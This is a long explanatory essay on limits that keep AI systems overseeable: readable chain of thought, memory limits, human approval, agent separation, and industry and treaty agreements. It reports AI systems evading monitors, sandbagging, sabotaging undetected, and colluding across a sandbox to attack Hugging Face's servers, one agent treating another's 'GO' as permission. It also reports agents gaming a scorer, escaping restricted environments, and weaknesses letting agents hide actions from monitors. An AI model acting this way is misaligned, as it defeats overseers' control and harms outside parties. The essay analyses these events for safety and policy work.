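If each round takes the same number of layers, doubling a model's depth squares the number of swaps it could combine but only doubles the number of steps it could complete in a calculation with no shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that depth only has to grow with the logarithm of the length for problems like the cups. They concluded that adding depth is a more efficient way to solve these problems than having the model write out more steps. A small change in design can therefore weaken the limit a great deal for some kinds of reasoning and very little for others.

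### Reasoning that people can read

Models could still do hard reasoning despite the limit on a single pass, because developers let them write out intermediate steps before answering. This moved much of the reasoning into a *chain of thought*, text that people or other programs can read to monitor the models.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for keeping that text readable in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. A monitor can search a chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, possibly before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons why the text might reveal such intentions. Some tasks are too long for the model to do without writing, and models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. The second reason is weaker,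 because training can change that tendency. Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models this way fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

This design blocks long, complicated plans that leave no trace. It offers less protection against harm that takes little thought, such as approving a fraudulent payment. It also relies on the text being readable, which the theorems do not guarantee. They show that a model has to store intermediate results somewhere, but a private code would work as well as English.

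OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* measures how well monitoring works by multiplying the share of bad behaviour that the monitor flags by the share of good behaviour that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the bad cases and clears 80 per cent of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone.

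A model's written reasoning is still an incomplete account of what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. These figures may understate how useful the text is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful by other measures.

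### Astra and reasoning without text

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and that the models struggled to control it. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed.

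According to the same overview, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, so its ability to evade monitors may be largely confined to tasks that take little reasoning. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Most of the worrying results came from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can do so but not how often it would unprompted. However, OpenAI found that the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring even better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

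Part of the concern about Astra is its design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, explains that part of the model is a *looped transformer*. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, while a looped one feeds the output of a block of layers back into that block several times before it writes anything. Each repetition adds depth, so the model can do more consecutive steps without writing text. The output fed back is a list of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese" because the model can process it but people cannot read it.

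Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 appeal to preserve readable reasoning, replied that the company had limited the loops. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports his claim that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, from 2023, could work out little in one pass, so Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. How reassuring this is depends on the task. By the calculation above, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps the model can complete when there is no shortcut, but it could square that number when the model can divide the work and combine the results.

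Several of the critics worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the design and add more loops. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. His company's later research partly supports both sides. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing out their reasoning if their initial training makes them better at predicting text, so some of the decline in monitorability would happen without loops. But some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

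Those findings concern two abilities that could help a model evade monitoring, not evasion itself. Inc. Russia notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their writing were no better at evading monitors. Still, OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, conceded in December that stronger base models can do more reasoning internally without showing it in the text, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He still thinks stronger independent monitors could track particular kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a sandbox.

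One recent result raises doubts about how developers use the reasoning they can still read. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame reports that it missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have provided a plausible excuse for each action, or the two related models may have the same blind spots, a risk the institute raises. OpenAI did not explain the result or state how many records the comparison covered, so it is too early to conclude that reading the reasoning generally makes violations harder to detect. Other experiments have found that it reveals problems that the actions alone do not.

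### What readable reasoning costs

Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. At those rates, a company that refused to use loops would need 2 to 10 times as much computing for the same performance. These studies cover looped transformers in general, and a model with only a few loops would presumably save less. Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder for competitors to distil, because they cannot copy steps they never see, but it can weaken the company's own oversight of the model.

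A developer can regain some readability by using a smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote little. The small model was easier to monitor but took more computing power. A company could accept the extra computing for an agent that controls a bank's computers but not for one that suggests recipes.

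Further training may also restore monitorability that earlier training has damaged. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought gives more information about its final output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, each for a different reason: pressure to write less, training against a monitor, and further training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method never consults a monitor, so it does not directly teach the model to fool one. These results are good evidence that the decline is at least partly reversible. It is less clear whether the method would work on a looped model that no longer needs to write its reasoning down, or whether text that helps predict an answer would also reveal the motive behind it.

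Developers currently decide for themselves whether to accept these drawbacks. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that they had been raising concerns about whether the company's models would stay legible. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account. A standard that bound every company would reduce the commercial disadvantage of keeping reasoning readable, but the companies would have to be willing to agree to it.

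### Systems that forget

A language model's parameters stay the same while it runs, so the model keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. This blocks scenarios in which a system slowly gathers information about its overseers, learns from failed attempts to escape or carries out a plan over several months. A smaller advantage is that each conversation begins with fresh instructions. Gamage found that some prohibitions lose their effect in long conversations.

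Memory is easy to add from outside the model. A user can save the model's notes in a file and paste them into the next conversation. Alenezi describes how companies do this systematically, with separate stores for summaries of past tasks, general knowledge and individual users' preferences. Software searches these stores and adds whatever is relevant to the model's next prompt, so the system as a whole retains information that the model itself does not.

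An agent may not need built-in memory if it can edit a shared document, send an email or leave a comment in a program's code, because a later copy can read what it wrote. Preventing this would mean wiping or checking everything the agent can write to, which is hard when its job is to write code or documents.

Some threats don't require memory. Training could leave a model with a tendency to misbehave whenever it sees a certain signal, and every copy would have that tendency from the start. Identical copies might also make the same choice in the same situation without communicating. Developers also pass information from one generation of models to the next when they train new models on text that older ones produced. OpenAI found that training on such text can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, which suggests that the text may pass on more than useful knowledge.

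Preventing a system from remembering earlier sessions adds little work for short questions but a lot for long projects. If a project takes 20 working sessions and the system must repeat all the earlier work at the start of each one, it does 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 sessions' worth of work instead of 20. Customers who want an agent to manage a project for a month would probably add memory themselves or buy from a company that offers it.

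Developers also have reasons to make models forget within a single task. Kahn describes a technique called Prefix Sliding, which saves computing power by keeping the original request and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discarding much of the reasoning in between. Kahn includes it among the designs that can destroy part of the chain of thought. Unless the developer stores a separate copy of the discarded text, investigators can't read it either.

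Limiting an agent to a memory that people can inspect is more practical than giving it no memory. If the agent's notes are in plain text, its operator can read them, restrict who has access and delete those the agent no longer needs. The agent can then work on long projects, though this requires some storage and checking. This protection would weaken if developers switched to numerical memories, which would save space but be as hard to read as the numbers inside a looped transformer.

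## Human approval and the separation of AI agents

A memory in plain text protects people only if somebody reads it. Companies that run AI agents can also require a person to approve each important action before an agent takes it. They can keep agents apart, too, so that the agents cannot share information or divide up a task.

Human approval prevents an agent from doing serious damage before anyone notices, for example by wiping a hospital's records or emptying a bank account in seconds. It also delays an agent that needs to gain access step by step. In Luuk's simulation, authorization steps made a superintelligent agent almost five times slower at digital tasks. Separating agents blocks threats that depend on cooperation, such as one agent finding a weakness that only another has the access to exploit. It also makes it harder for an agent to collude with the one that checks its work.

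Both constraints leave gaps. A person may approve a harmful action that looks harmless, and an agent with enough access needs no partners.

### How many reviewers approval takes

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, a number Anthropic gave in September 2026. If, for illustration, each agent asks for approval once an hour and each review takes two minutes, the agents create 60,000 minutes of reviewing every hour. That would require 1,000 people working without pause.

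Agents can also work through the night. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so the company would need about 4,200 reviewers, even if none of them took a break. If faster models doubled the number of requests, the company would need twice as many.

The company could require approval only for important actions. If one request in a hundred qualified, ten reviewers at a time would be enough. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are important, and a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look routine.

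### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have long used a form of approval called code review. A programmer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, and a colleague checks it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at an unnamed software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year.

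The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90 per cent of its changes to AI. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
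| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew faster, tripling over the study. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of unreviewed changes increased roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

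This did not cause any obvious drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. Reviewers also still scrutinised AI's work. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to completion.

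These measures can miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and a single disastrous change would hardly affect them. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it. The study is good evidence that human review can decline quickly when output grows, but it does not show how much safety the company lost.

### Approving without understanding

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have checked it. People tend to accept automated advice without checking it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. They are more likely to do this when they are overloaded or have lost the skills needed to check.

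*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) brings together several findings on how automation can weaken human oversight. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people's skills fade. In randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in 2026, developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said this year, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

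Bodkin and colleagues also examined public code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell by 64 per cent on changes that showed signs of AI use and by 54 per cent on other changes. AI may not explain the whole decline, since comments fell in both groups, although the second group probably included AI-written code that left no trace. Fewer comments are also only indirect evidence that reviewers paid less attention.

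A 1996 experiment by Mosier and others found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. A company could make reviewers accountable by recording who approved what and following up on some of the decisions. Without such measures, its approval rule may remain while reviewers stop doing the checking that made it useful.

### When review falls behind

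The safest response to a backlog is to make the agents wait. In the example above, 100 reviewers could handle 3,000 requests an hour, so each of the 30,000 agents would get one action approved every ten hours. The constraint would still work, but the company would lose most of what it was paying for, so its managers would have a strong reason to relax it. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up by letting work bypass human review, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

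Reviewers could instead check a random sample. Bodkin and colleagues propose this for AI research, in the form of an audit in which the people responsible for a piece of work have to explain it without AI's help. If they cannot, the company may not release anything that depends on that work until they can. If a fraction *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is

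1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. The same chance takes 90 audits if 5 per cent would fail, and about 46,000 if one in 10,000 would. Sampling is therefore good for discovering that a whole department has stopped understanding its work, but poor at catching one catastrophic action. Audits also usually come too late to prevent harm, and an agent that could predict which actions people would check could behave well on those. Nobody has yet tried the audits in practice.

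Companies can also have AI systems review the requests, which nearly eliminates the shortage of reviewers but creates a new danger that the reviewer and the agent will make the same mistakes. Suppose 30 requests an hour, or one in 1,000, are harmful, and the AI reviewer misses a tenth of them. If its errors are unrelated to the agent's, three harmful requests get through each hour. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent and overlooks whatever the agent overlooked, all 30 could get through. An agent might also learn to write requests that persuade the reviewer.

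Bodkin and colleagues reject AI review as a substitute for human understanding until someone proves it adequate. That is a reasonable standard for systems that could cause a catastrophe, but human review does not meet it either. A hurried person who approves everything may catch less than a mediocre AI reviewer. Companies can combine the two by having AI check every action and pass the suspicious ones to a person, who then has time to think. This still depends on the AI reviewer noticing which actions are suspicious.

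### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, the separation of AI agents failed on a large scale at OpenAI. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service for installing software. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

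Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Many had been stuck on tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scoring worked. They expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, but OpenAI's version of the test did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

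METR found that by cooperating, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Other agents refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as permission and continued. Requiring an agent to wait for approval does not prevent unauthorized actions if the agent accepts approval from anyone.

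### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, one team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting internet access that it should not have had. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to agents in the same kind of test, and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, OpenAI repaired and rebuilt it, which erased their messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way to leave messages in the same service. This is the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem that Yudkowsky describes.

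OpenAI did not detect the activity that led it to discover the attack until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. More reviewers might not have helped, because people had already looked at the evidence, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were.

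OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they may do less well on the next one.

Besides pausing some training, OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An overworked team that missed this deadline would lose work instead of letting a possible attack continue. Half an hour is still a long time for agents, which exchanged an average of nearly 300 messages per half-hour during the incident. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically. False alarms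 would then interrupt research more often, and managers might respond by narrowing the definition of "severe".

The test was unusual because the agents had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and, in many cases, an exceptional amount of computing power. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that it uses in its products made models over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems. The incident therefore shows that separation can fail badly, but it does not show that such failures would be common in everyday use.

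METR's investigation also had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long records to examine and, like others who oversee AI agents, too little time to read them all closely, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Safe components, unsafe combinations

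OpenAI concludes that weaknesses that look minor on their own can combine into a path for an attack. Spera (2026) proves a simple version of this point in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. His model has a set of capabilities and a set of rules by which certain capabilities together produce another. The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is every capability reachable from it by applying the rules repeatedly.

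Suppose a city council uses two agents to buy building work. One can read the builders' sealed bids (*r*) but cannot contact anyone outside the council. The other can email builders (*e*) but cannot see the bids. The council wants to prevent a leak (*f*), which requires both abilities:

- cl({r}) = {r}, so the first agent cannot leak a bid.
- cl({e}) = {e}, so the second cannot either.
- cl({r, e}) = {r, e, f}, so the two together can.

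A bid could leak without either agent malfunctioning, and an inspector who tested each agent separately would pass both. In a fault tree, *r* and *e* sit under an AND gate, so a leak requires both. The agents also need a way to pass information to each other, which separation is meant to remove. If both can write to the same calendar, they may still have one.

Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is not new, since security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions into dangerous ones. His theorem shows that separate tests cannot guarantee the safety of a combination, but it does not show that most combinations are dangerous. He also found that 42.6 per cent of 900 records of AI systems using several tools contained a step that needed two or more earlier results. This suggests that such dependencies are common, but the figure does not show how many could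 cause harm. Spera has a commercial interest in the subject because a provisional patent covers his methods.

If a company knows all the rules, a computer can quickly work out what a given group of agents could do together. Finding the dangerous groups is harder, because 30,000 agents form about 450 million pairs and some dangers may involve three or more agents. The list of rules will probably also be incomplete. At OpenAI, the agents relied on software flaws that nobody had known about, so no earlier list would have included them.

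Engineers who study accidents reached a similar view long before AI agents existed. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, because safety depends on how the components, including the people and the organisation, interact. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some of the teams involved knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation did not act on this knowledge. The team at OpenAI that noticed the message board in May was in a similar position to those teams.

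Keeping agents completely apart would also make them much less useful. OpenAI trains models to divide work among several agents because this makes them faster, and it believes the unauthorized communication resulted from that training. A company that wants its agents to cooperate can give them one official channel, record what they send through it, and set permissions for the whole group instead of for each agent. Somebody then has to read the record, and at two minutes each, the 70,000 messages and files from July would take one person about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

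## Agreements between companies and between states

A company can make its own agents wait for approval, but not those of its competitors. If caution delays it by several months, a rival with weaker safeguards may overtake it and build the dangerous system instead, which would shift the threat to that rival. Several AI companies said in 2026 that they wanted to slow down together, and MIRI's draft treaty would bind countries too.

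### Why each side races

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause work on more powerful models. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

A and B would both rather pause together than race each other, because a joint pause gives them time for safety work. But A scores 2 points more by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race, and each scores 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

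Now suppose that inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a developer that breaks the pause, early enough for the other to resume work and restore the tie at 4 points each. The cheat can expect 4p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 6p. This is less than the 8 points for pausing if *p* is above one third. At a *p* of 0.5, the scores become:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 8, 8 | 3, 7 |
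| A races | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

With verification, each of two developers does best by pausing if it expects the other to pause, and by racing if it expects the other to race. Verification can therefore keep a joint pause going, but the developers still need some reason to trust each other enough to start one.

The share of cheaters that inspectors must catch depends on how much a developer values winning alone. If winning alone were worth 20 points instead of 10, inspectors would have to catch more than three quarters of cheaters. But a developer that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence might value winning at less than 8, and would then have no reason to break a joint pause even without inspectors. People who disagree about whether an agreement is possible often disagree about these values.

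### Pauses that companies set for themselves

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic relaxed its commitment for the reason given in the first table. The new condition also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

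According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it stopped training its most capable models because one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a judgement it would make itself.

During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It announced this on 23 October. Meanwhile, the safety organisations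 METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

These pauses gave OpenAI time for real repairs. But they set the company back little compared with a long halt, and they did not depend on competitors pausing too. They are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop for long enough to lose its lead.

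OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release protects the public from misuse of that model but does not stop the company from using it internally or building a successor. OpenAI has since tested one, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

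In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for its competitors. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that OpenAI would match this commitment.

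Embedded evaluators could make cheating easier to catch, which changes the choice in the second table. But they would have to be free to tell other companies or a regulator what they found, because reporting only to the host company gives its competitors no assurance.

Coordinating the pace is legally harder, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei wants the American government to grant a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

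*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal under which developers would pause when tests revealed dangerous capabilities, faces the same antitrust problem. It sets out four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, or share an auditor and all pause if any one model failed. Alternatively, the law could require them to test their models and pause. A legal duty should avoid much of the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with its competitors. It would also bind companies that had refused to make a deal.

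On 30 November Amodei disclosed in a second essay that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

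Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Such a law would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the period before one system can help build the next. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. But Anthropic's own rule exempts alignment and security research, which a regulator might find hard to distinguish from research that also makes models more capable.

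Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company's documents give the original date and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because its stock-market prospectus in October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) replies that the company is making other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from capability work to safety.

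The delay also has to be compared with Anthropic's current pace. METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. If all of Anthropic's work had sped up that much, the company could stop for six weeks, work for six more, and still make as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks at the old pace.

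On the day Amodei published his second essay, other companies asked for binding rules. OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with developers required to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases. However, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

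David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that they can afford the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. Congress could exempt small models to avoid this, but safety advocates have long warned that small models, especially open-weight ones, can also be dangerous. An exemption would protect competition but leave any dangerous small models outside the rules.

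### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company would do four things:

- monitor its models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
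- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it as well;
- appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A signatory that stopped complying would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

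The companies met government officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. They are to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they will "aim" to have board committees meet by the January deadline. As of early December, none of these deadlines had passed, so there was no record of compliance to judge yet.

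The accord may uncover faults that a company would otherwise miss. It includes no commitment to pause or slow down, so it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. If the companies later made an agreement about pace, auditors with access to several of them could help verify it.

### If only one country stops

An American law would not bind developers in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without making others comply, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it, and it warns the United States not to squander its advantage.

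mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could nevertheless slow down alone. The need to coordinate with China rests on the premise that China would otherwise overtake. That may be wrong if Chinese companies progress quickly mainly because they can copy a leader. In that case they might slow down after reaching the level where the Americans had stopped. They might also use the time to learn to lead. Without a trial, estimates such as six months describe how soon a rival could draw level, not how soon it would build something more dangerous.

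### The treaty as an institution

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China, which would form its Executive Council. They could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. Keeping the council small would let it change the rules quickly, while the treaty would be open to as many countries as possible. The technical body that updates the training limits would also coordinate inspections.

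To enforce the training limits, members would have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections that members demand of one another. Voluntary registration would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Officials could track new chips by following production from the few factories that make them, but tracking only new chips would not be enough. If the world's stock grew from 10 million to 100 million, a group of 100,000 chips that was already hidden would shrink from 1 per cent of the total to 0.1 per cent, but it could still train the same model.

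The treaty would require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. Inspectors would determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later allow fewer visits and a wider range of uses.

Members would also have to check that nobody was doing forbidden research. They would interview the people with the necessary skills, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers.

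The restrictions would last until building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Before lifting them, governments might require years of proven success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse. The treaty aims for a long delay followed by safe development, so it would eliminate the threat only if researchers worked out how to build superintelligence safely during the delay.

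### What "technically sufficient" means

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it "today" (late 2025). They do not claim that governments are willing to do so. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows.

The technical claim becomes weaker the longer an agreement is delayed, because better methods and new uses of inference would make the training limit less effective, and governments might build secret facilities. A year has already passed since the proposal. Scher and colleagues say the agreement could also fail because of covert state projects or countries that remain outside it. Their claim is an informed judgement, since nobody has built the inspection system and they concede that it is hard to predict how well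 the safeguards against these failures would work.

Scher and colleagues also accept a risk by letting countries keep their chips so that people can continue using existing AI systems. A government could expel the inspectors from a legal data centre and start training. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would pass the treaty's training limit in less than three hours and Aguirre's much higher limit in about four months. Other members would notice the expulsion immediately, but they might have only months to respond. If members had instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

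### States that refuse to join

Under the proposal, the United States and China could first encourage other countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect that this would attract nearly every country. Those that still refused would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, members could escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

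This is plausible for a country that depends on imported chips and has few allies willing to smuggle them in. Existing export controls have been less effective against Chinese companies, which could rent chips abroad, but under the treaty China would help enforce the restrictions, which would also cover rented data centres in member states. A nuclear-armed state with its own chip industry would be much harder to coerce. Scher and colleagues think a sufficiently worried coalition could suppress any remaining project. They do not test this belief, which depends on members fearing superintelligence more than a dangerous confrontation.

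### Convincing a rival

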